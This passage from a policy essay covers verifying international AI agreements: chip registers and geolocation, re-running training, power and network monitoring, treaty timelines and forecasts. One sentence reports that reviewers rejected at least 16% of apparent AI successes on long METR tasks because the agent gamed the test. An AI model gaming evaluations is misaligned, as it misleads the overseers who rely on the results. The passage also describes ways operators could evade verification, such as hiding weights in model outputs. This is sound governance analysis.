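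### Counting and locating chips

Export records do not show where chips end up. Epoch AI cites US charges that employees of the server maker Super Micro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to an intermediary that sent them on to China.

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with a list. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such visits as deployable now, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the Super Micro indictment alleges that smugglers showed inspectors non-working replicas. The paper recommends that inspectors check whether the equipment runs.

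Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send particular chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within a day or two. Owners would not know in advance which chips would be requested. If 1% of the chips on a register were missing, 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one missing chip. The chance is about the same for a register of 100,000 chips or a million. The United States would first need a central register, which does not exist, and trained staff to receive the chips.

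A cheaper method times a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply arrives ten milliseconds after the request, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since ordinary network delays also slow replies. Engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. The method only works once a chip is installed and online, so it cannot track a shipment.

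The main dispute is now over whether to require such checks. The US Chip Security Act, which would require them for exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026 but was still pending in November. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the measures "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though not in writing, that the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

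### Re-running part of a training run

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that its declared work used up nearly all of its chips' time. In practice it could work like this:

1. The company records each job, including the code, the data and the chips it used. During training, it saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
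2. The verifier picks a few intervals at random.
3. A secure computing site that both sides trust starts from one saved copy, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next copy.
4. The verifier adds up the confirmed jobs and subtracts them from the total time available.

Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the verifier can account for 7 million of them. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, so the remaining 200,000 hours would cover only 3% of the run. If the same gap recurred every month, it would cover about a third of the run after a year, so the verifier has to keep a running total of unaccounted-for hours.

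Repeating a computation can produce slightly different results, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order. This makes it harder to distinguish a genuine record from a false one. DeepSeek published software in 2026 that avoids the problem, apparently with little loss of speed. The secure site is a bigger obstacle, because it would handle some of a company's most valuable code and data. Scher and Thiergart call a site that rival states both trust "a tall order".

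### What a power meter can and cannot reveal

Sensors on a chip's power supply would expose much less. Training has a recognisable power pattern because updating the model's weights after each batch of data draws power differently from the rest of the work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of one Nvidia H200 chip for five seconds at a time. Their program distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen before.

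Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor only on recordings of permitted work, so that anything else would raise an alarm. The monitor caught all 188 scored periods of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the company corrupts those recordings, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. A verifier could test the monitor with known training work, though this would not expose every kind of corruption.

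These results come from one chip and concern the type of work. The amount of work is much harder to measure. A meter shows total energy, which depends on how many operations the chip performs and how much energy each one takes. Suppose a company declares 100 operations, and each could take between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy. The verifier has to accept any reading up to 120 units. If the declared work took only 80, the other 40 could have powered 50 undeclared operations at 0.8 each.

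Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, did this calculation with measurements from Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because chips work faster in some formats than others. It fell to about 6% when they assumed that the verifier could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions. Power meters are therefore much more useful for supplementing re-runs than for replacing them.

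### Taps on the network and features on the chip

Verifiers could also check the data that enter and leave a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every outside connection to turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the data change. The verifier receives only the hashes. It can later select some at random, and a secure facility then checks that the underlying data match the hashes and the declared work. Optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

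The device could not detect a secret computation whose results never leave the building. A company might also hide information in a model's normal answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, under the worst assumptions, a company could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a very large data centre this way in less than three days. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, but the hardware had not been built when they published the design.

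Scher and Thiergart suggest a simpler measure, which is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently. To check this, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code.

Security features inside the chips could reveal the most. Some chips already accept only approved software and can prove their identity with a secret key. Future versions might keep a protected log of everything they run. But China would have to trust chips of American design, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which found that no single technique can rule out hidden flaws if a highly capable adversary had access to a chip's design or manufacture.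 Kimpson and colleagues say there is not yet a secure way to read out a chip's own activity data.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Staff can reveal violations that no sensor would pick up, such as a decision to give inspectors a different model from the one in use. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report dangers, but an international programme would also have to protect people from their own governments. Its value would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

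Interviews have a similar weakness, since a few well-prepared people may be able to lie consistently. Better lie detection could help, but governments could easily abuse it. Baker and colleagues propose that whistleblowers report privately and only on a narrow range of subjects, to protect trade secrets.

### Two states declare their data centres

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every AI data centre above 10 MW. They could check the declarations as follows:

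1. **Exchange lists.** Each government gives the location, power, owner, and number and type of chips for every site.
2. **Compare the lists with images.** Each side looks for undeclared buildings with the cooling equipment of a data centre, and for declared sites that seem too large or too small.
3. **Compare the lists with chip sales.** Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could account for much of the rest, leaving around a million.
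4. **Visit a sample.** Inspectors choose sites and chips at random and check that the chips are there and working.
5. **Follow up discrepancies.** If the chips sold to a company greatly exceed those it declares, the other side can ask for documents and then for a visit at short notice.

Chip sales are important because they provide a second way to find undeclared sites. Analysts can search satellite images for undeclared buildings and sales data for chips that are not linked to any declared building. A government would have to evade both checks to hide a large site.

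Outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need roughly 10 MW, if nobody tries to hide them. One image-recognition program that Koopmanschap and Barten cite identified every site above 10 MW in its sample but none of the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. These estimates rely on public sources, so intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

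Whether a hidden site of 10,000 H100s matters depends on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to prohibit training above a fixed limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. An inspection system that misses a site of this size could therefore be adequate for a treaty with the highest limit but nearly useless for one with the lowest.

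A limit in megawatts would also treat the two countries differently. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb is 10,000 H100-equivalents for 10 MW. Horinger has fewer than 5,000 for the same power, partly because Huawei's chips are less efficient. An American site just below the limit could therefore have about twice the computing capacity of a Chinese one. Better chips would also raise the capacity of undeclared sites every year. The two governments would do better to set the limit in H100-equivalents and use power as a cross-check.

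### Which goals can governments check?

| What governments need | Goal | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Information available from outside | Labels on generated content | Post test files and see whether platforms label them |
| | Disclosure that a caller is a machine | Make test calls |
| | Published safety frameworks | Read them |
| | Declaration of large data centres | Compare images, chip sales and electricity use |
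| Cooperation on site | Number of chips at a declared site | Count serial numbers and test the equipment |
| | A data centre that stays switched off | Cut the power and monitor the site |
| | Security of model weights | Inspect the defences |
| | Tests before release | Give evaluators access to the model |
| New technology | No secret training at a working data centre | Re-run samples, with sensors or network taps |
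| | A limit on computation in training | Account for nearly all chip-hours |
| | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Compare the two without revealing their weights |

New technology is needed largely to keep data centres working and their secrets safe during verification. An inspector needs only very simple equipment to confirm that a building has no power. Confirming that thousands of chips are being used only to answer customers' questions is much harder. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access, such as letting them stay permanently at a site, can often replace missing technology. That would be technically easier but would demand more of the companies and governments involved.

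Government institutes can already test models together, but they usually have to take the developer's word that they received the right model. Secure chips could let evaluators test a model without seeing its weights and later confirm that customers were using the same model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-equipped state, and even a perfectly secure test provides little useful information if it measures the wrong thing.

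Some goals remain unachievable in every category, such as confirming that a rival has a human make the final decision to use its nuclear weapons.

### Do chip checks still work if training needs fewer chips?

Critics of chip-based rules point out that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that required 10,000 chips today would need 1,250 in three years, too few for satellites to find reliably. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, which would subject more companies to the rules and make checks more expensive.

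Koopmanschap and Barten agree that this would eventually defeat the search for hidden sites. They expect checks on known sites and new chips to last longer, because a verifier can track each chip regardless of how many a violation requires. Very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, three firms supply the fast memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. A registry that began at the factory would therefore cover most future chips. It would help much less with chips that owners already have, and their number grows the longer the registry is delayed.

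Developers can also spread training over many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* notes that each site might fall below the reporting threshold, even if the agreement forbids the combined operation. This is a good reason to count chips as well as buildings. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, which would make an agreement much more intrusive.

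Open-weight models, which anyone can download, pose a different problem. A chip registry cannot recall weights once a developer has released them, and users can train the model further with far less computation than the original training required. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets its limit for such further training at a tenth of the limit for the original run. This stricter limit would not address a model that was already dangerous when it was released. Useful checks on open models therefore have to happen before release, while the developer still controls the only copies.

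Heavy use of computation after the main training run may be the most serious difficulty. Developers improve models by having them attempt many problems and then adjusting the weights, and they can get better answers by letting a finished model work for longer. A limit on the original training run would cover neither. This kind of training may also be hard to detect with sensors, because a model practising on problems spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, the hardest training to detect consisted of small updates mixed with ordinary use. Their program detected 48–88% of it when that method was absent from the program's training data, and at least 98% after they added a rule specifically for detecting the update.

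Chip counts would still give an upper limit on how much of this work a country could do at once, since practice runs, longer answers and large numbers of AI agents all use chips. But they cannot show how capable any one model has become. An agreement about dangerous abilities therefore needs repeated tests of the models themselves, including after developers improve them. Chip checks can help evaluators find the sites where those models run.

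## Fitting policy schedules to the pace of AI

Verification tools take years to build, and treaties take years to negotiate and ratify. Developers keep improving their models in the meantime, so a rule that suits the models of 2027 may take effect when companies are selling something quite different.

### How long agreements take

| Agreement | Talks or proposal | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
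| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | January 1989 | 25 |
| UN climate convention | February 1991 | March 1994 | 37 |
| Partial Test Ban | October 1958 | October 1963 | 60 |
| Kyoto Protocol | August 1995 | February 2005 | 114 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | April 2027 at the earliest | At least 60 |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | August 2024; fines for general-purpose models from August 2026 | 40, or 64 until the fines |

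Ratification took much of this time. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in nine months and the climate convention in fifteen, and governments spent the rest of the time ratifying them. Talks can also speed up suddenly when the politics change. The partial test ban took five years, but the three governments wrote the final text in ten days.

Governments that want a fast agreement can prepare a text before it has enough political support to pass, and choose rules that do not need new ratification. They can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it takes effect. Countries applied the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) this way for nearly half a century.

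### How far AI moves in three years

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, the nonprofit that compared the companies' safety frameworks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each agent's results. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

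From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimates a doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months, for models released after 2023. METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

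If the doubling time is *d* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a negotiation of *t* months. A 36-month negotiation spans about five doublings at seven months each, which is a 35-fold increase. At four months each, it spans nine doublings, a 512-fold increase. If tasks start at a 40-hour working week, they would grow to about eight months of full-time work for a person at the slower rate and about ten years at the faster rate.

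Small differences in the doubling time have a large effect over 36 months. The 95% interval around METR's 129-day estimate is 104 to 158 days, so even if the trend continues unchanged, the increase could be anywhere from about 120-fold to 1,500-fold.

Other measures change more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter doubles every nine months. The computation used in a single training run is a separate measure, which Epoch AI estimated grew four- to fivefold a year at the frontier between 2010 and 2024.

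| Measure | Pace | Change over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, 2019–2025 | Doubles every 7 months | 35-fold |
| Task length, round figure for models since 2023 | Doubles every 4 months | 512-fold |
| Task length, November 2026 update | Doubles every 3.6 months | About 1,000-fold |
| Computing capacity added per quarter | Doubles every 9 months | 16-fold |
| Computation in frontier training runs, 2010–2024 | Grows 4- to 5-fold a year | 64- to 125-fold |

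The Epoch Capabilities Index does not fit into this table. It combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra and higher than the trend for earlier reasoning models predicted. But the index has no natural unit, so a model that scores 174 is not twice as capable as one that scores 87. It is more useful for ranking models and noticing when progress speeds up.

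### What longer tasks mean for risk

A 512-fold increase in task length does not imply a 512-fold increase in danger. The time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people. METR's tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the time horizon is weak evidence of whether a model can persuade voters or help a novice grow a virus. It also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone, although people often read it that way.

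Even within software, the same proportional increase in task length can be much harder for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from this range, where longer tasks were barely harder.

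Measurements of the longest tasks are also weak. In January 2026, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Metavert also notes that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on such tasks because the agent had gamed the test. METR has since added longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

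For a policy schedule, errors in the measured length of AI time horizons matter less than errors in how fast they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a plausible systematic error in the human task completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that shifts the date of any given horizon by only about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

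A stronger objection concerns real work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations for its update, and its staff judged none of them useful. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail at three-quarters of the coding tasks of one complex type.

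Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with extrapolations from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If AI improved as fast on real work as on benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 20 months. Naam argues that AI is improving more slowly on real work, so the delay would grow. Even so, 20 months is less time than any agreement in the first table needs to get from first talks or proposal to entry into force.

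Task length is therefore a reasonable sign that rules will become outdated quickly, but a poor basis for deciding how strict they should be, which requires tests of the specific danger.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

Scholars call the underlying problem Collingridge's dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

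Open-weight models are a clear example because nobody can recall them after release. In November 2026, Epoch AI's researchers showed that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This evidence is unusually good, but it came too late to keep the model's abilities away from attackers.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warned in July that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. This is in one respect more worrying than Collingridge's concern that late action would be expensive, because the panel allows that late action may not work at all. *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the research lawmakers need to write good rules is lagging too.

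Some evidence is missing simply because companies keep it private. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. That is a legitimate commercial concern, but a government could let officials see such evidence in confidence. Waiting for more science would not make this evidence available.

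Neither warning justifies every early rule, because an early rule can also be wrong. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct. For AI agreements, this means rules that governments can tighten or relax without starting a new negotiation.

### Compute thresholds that officials can revise

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no compute threshold. Negotiators added one in December 2023, and the final law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. When the threshold was added, GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, was one of very few models above it.

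The figure works as a first filter:

1. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size.
3. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.
4. The Commission can change the figure itself through a delegated act. The European Parliament or the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

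This is much faster than amending the law. Regulators can also apply a numerical cutoff before anyone has tested the model. California's SB 53 sets its cutoff at 10²⁶ operations. The California law is less flexible because the legislature has to adopt any updates, which a state agency recommends every year from 2027.

The number of models above a fixed training compute threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI counted more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. It also forecasts that a relative threshold, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would add only about 14 to 16 models a year.

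A relative threshold suits a regulator with few staff, but a dangerous model is still dangerous after someone else trains a bigger one. As training methods improve, a regulator has to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same danger, but raise it to keep its workload manageable. Officials can reduce this conflict by using training computation only to decide which models to test, and basing the strict duties on the test results.

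### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated measure if a stated event occurs or an AI model gains a stated capability. The companies' safety frameworks contain many of these commitments, and governments could make them to each other too. For example, governments could agree that if two national institutes find that a model can break into a power grid without human help, each government will require its developers to protect the weights of such models to an agreed standard.

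The main advantage is that governments can agree even if their forecasts differ. A government that expects such a model next year gets the protection it wants, while one that expects it in twenty years gives up almost nothing, because it doesn't expect the duty to apply until then.

The trigger has to come well before the danger, because safeguards take time to build. If a safeguard takes *L* months and the relevant ability doubles every *d* months, the trigger should be no higher than the dangerous level divided by 2^(*L*/*d*). Suppose experts think a danger begins when agents can complete 160-hour tasks, and the safeguard takes a year to build. The trigger should then be about 49 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and 20 hours if it is four months. A trigger based on the old trend would therefore come too late under the new one.

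Governments may also disagree about whether a model has reached the trigger. Suppose a treaty required extra safeguards once AI had doubled the speed of a company's research progress. METR estimated that in October Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone had raised the speed 1.7-fold. Governments could cite the twofold total and the upper end of the range to argue for acting, or the 1.7 to argue against it.

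The text should therefore name the institution that decides and state what happens if the evidence is unclear. A sensible default would be to apply the safeguard temporarily while evaluators do more tests. This would give companies a reason to share evidence quickly, since uncertainty would cost them money.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

Many agreements set a date on which the parties must reconsider them. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also review the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. A fixed date helps because it puts the subject on the agenda without political effort.

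At four months per doubling, four years contain twelve doublings, so a four-year review interval is far too slow for rules on frontier models. More fundamentally, a review need not change anything. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed final document.

An expiry clause puts more pressure on governments, because the agreement ends unless they renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a similar clause, which required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for a limited time. The deadline gave states without nuclear weapons something to bargain with. In 1995 the parties made the treaty permanent as part of a package that included a promise to finish a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996.

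A fixed-term agreement may come up for renewal when relations are bad, and a government that dislikes it can simply let it expire. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term from 2011. The two governments extended it once, for five years, and it expired in February 2026 with no successor.

An AI agreement could reduce this risk by letting only its most disputed limits expire. A cap on training might lapse after two years unless the parties renewed it, which would reassure governments that fear locking in a mistake. The exchange of information and the inspectors' access would continue, so the parties would not have to rebuild them if they later wanted a new cap.

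### Annexes and bodies that can change the details

Negotiators can also put details that will soon be out of date into an annex that the parties can change without ratification. The ozone treaties' adjustment rule allows this for cuts in listed chemicals, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar arrangement for its lists of substances under inspection. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The parties agreed in November 2019 to add this group of chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020 without new ratification.

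That was quick for a treaty with 193 parties, but it took 27 months from the attack. At four months per doubling, AI task length would have grown more than a hundredfold in that time. The parties also acted by consensus, so one determined government could have delayed the process much longer. A majority rule like the one for ozone would be faster, but governments accept such rules only if they know roughly what a majority could impose on them. For AI, an annex might contain the compute threshold, the list of required tests and the template for incident notices, while the treaty itself would specify who has duties and what kind.

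A standing body can act between meetings of all the parties. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has 36 members and writes safety standards for aircraft and airports in 193 states. It adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the standard takes effect unless a majority of all the states object, usually within about three months. This procedure lets specialists keep the rules up to date without needing approval from every parliament.

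A state that can't or won't meet an aviation standard can notify the organisation that its own rules differ. This option makes delegation acceptable, but it would leave a serious gap in an AI agreement if one of the two leading countries used it. The United States has also rejected centralised international control over AI, so it would probably refuse a body with broad powers. A narrower power might have a better chance of being accepted. For instance, a small council could require extra tests for 90 days after a serious incident, and the requirement would lapse unless governments confirmed it.

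### Two forecasts more than twenty years apart

How much flexibility governments need depends partly on when they expect much more powerful AI. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute had published much later dates in June, from a survey of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events.

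| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, then AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | AI on the market that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
| Date | Replacing researchers: likely in 2027. Beating top experts: 35–65% chance before 2028 | Median expert 2050; median superforecaster 2047 |
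| Assumption | No substantial deliberate slowdown | It happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely |
| Main evidence | METR's assessment of Anthropic, with several models and extrapolations | Judgments collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026 |

The forecasts are partly about different things. A company could automate its own AI research years before AI could do the work of every lawyer and manager at an acceptable price. But the AI Futures Project also expects AI that beats top experts at almost everything, possibly by the end of 2027, which is incompatible with a median of 2050.

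The experts' answers also vary widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it happens this century. Given the 80% chance that it does, the overall chance by 2039 is roughly one in five. A government that took only the 2050 date from this survey would ignore a substantial risk of an earlier arrival.

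Both forecasts have weaknesses. The AI Futures Project's methods rely heavily on one company's unusually fast year and on researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Its forecasts also change a lot. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that replaces a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. Less than three months later, the group made its largest revision of the year. Even under its fastest model, a speed-up like the one at Anthropic had been given less than a 4% chance.

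The expert panel answered before that evidence existed, and its short-term forecasts have already proved cautious. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, describes a similar experience in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and seven weeks later considered that forecast much too low. These errors concern software, so they are only modest evidence about other occupations, but they are a reason to give the faster dates more weight than the panel did in spring.

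### Which steps make sense on both forecasts?

If talks on a new treaty began in January 2027 and took 36 months, it would take effect in January 2030. That leaves twenty years to improve it on the panel's median, but on the AI Futures Project's forecast it comes more than two years after AI has replaced the best human researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, nearly two years before the treaty would take effect. This target is a company's plan rather than a neutral forecast, but governments should at least have rules ready in case it succeeds.

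Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause or substantially slow frontier development now, and that governments should follow with an international agreement. If they are right about 2027, a slower policy response could fail completely. But an immediate pause would delay useful products for years if the panel is right and the danger is still far off, and voters might then be less willing to accept a pause when one is needed. An if-then commitment to pause suits both forecasts better, although governments would have only months to agree on the trigger if the faster forecast is correct.

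Other steps would be a small burden if the slow forecast is right and could matter a great deal if the fast one is. Developers could report to their governments, in confidence, how much AI speeds up their own research. If the US government had routinely received METR's full evidence, officials could have judged the November forecasts themselves. Over twenty years, the reports would also provide a record of actual progress. Within weeks, governments could also agree on definitions and contacts for incident notices, which they would need whichever forecast proved right.

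A chip register would similarly benefit from an early start, because waiting makes it less complete. If the computing capacity that companies add keeps doubling every nine months, a nine-month delay roughly doubles the total capacity that isn't registered at the factory. That gap could be decisive in 2028, though it would matter less by 2050 because older chips eventually wear out or become obsolete.

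Waiting for a finished science of AI evaluation makes sense only if the slow forecast is right. Even those who trust the expert panel have little to gain by waiting, because governments can start with rough tests and replace them later through an annex.

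## Proposed sequences for the near and long term

Rough tests, incident contacts and a chip register could all be under way within a year. Researchers and officials have proposed several longer sequences for what governments should do next. These differ mainly in who starts and how much the first agreement covers, and most give the order of steps but not dates.

### A framework convention followed by protocols

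*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* asks whether a framework convention, with the details left to later protocols, would suit AI. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a specific design. Their plan, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has four parts:

1. **Convention.** States agree to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make decisions about it that people everywhere can accept. They set up a Conference of the Parties but leave most other institutions for later, so that arguments about them do not hold up the text.
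2. **Safety protocol.** A core group adopts strict rules on AI weapons and loss of control.
3. **Expansion.** The protocol eventually covers every state, because one unregulated developer could endanger all of them.
4. **Other protocols.** Separate talks deal with access, income from AI, concentration of power and military uses. They can run in parallel with the safety talks.

The only timing given is "as soon as possible". States can join each protocol separately, so talks can move on to the next protocol once enough states want it.

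The safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence from a national regulator that follows common standards. Only a joint international laboratory would be allowed to develop more dangerous systems, which would remove the temptation for competing companies and countries to cut corners. Nobody would be allowed to develop the most dangerous systems until safeguards improved. Governments with very different forecasts of AI progress could sign this protocol, since few systems would reach the upper tiers if AI advanced slowly.

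Officials would have to decide which tier a system belongs in, but they lack the tools to do it well. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest borrowing risk limits from other industries. Nuclear regulators, for instance, typically require the chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year, but nobody can estimate the danger of an AI model that precisely. Under the plan, officials would use the most cautious reasonable estimate when experts disagree, which would at least give developers a reason to improve the tests.

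The plan's other weakness is its slow pace. The Council of Europe's negotiations took about two years even without China, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026). Cass-Beggs and colleagues reply that the key states can work on the urgent protocol while everyone else agrees on the broad aims. But if those states can do that, they could also write the safety rules without a convention. The convention's main advantage is probably that it offers poorer states something in return for joining.

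### Washington and Beijing first

The United States and China could instead start alone and bring in other states later. No single source sets out this route, but existing talks and published proposals suggest an order. The two governments would first get the incident channel working and exchange testing methods, probably in 2027. They would then agree on what developers must do before releasing a powerful model, and finally invite other states to adopt these rules.

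Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written after the May summit, argues for starting with specific issues. It finds the conditions for comprehensive cooperation limited in the near term, but sees a shared interest in keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals. Bessent has said the United States would put its own "best practices" and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". China is unlikely to agree to extend the rules worldwide on those terms.

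The route depends on each government preferring mutual restraint to a race. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that restraint is the rational choice for both. Supporters of a race disagree because they see the rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate that view with payoffs like these, where the first number in each pair is the American one:

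| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

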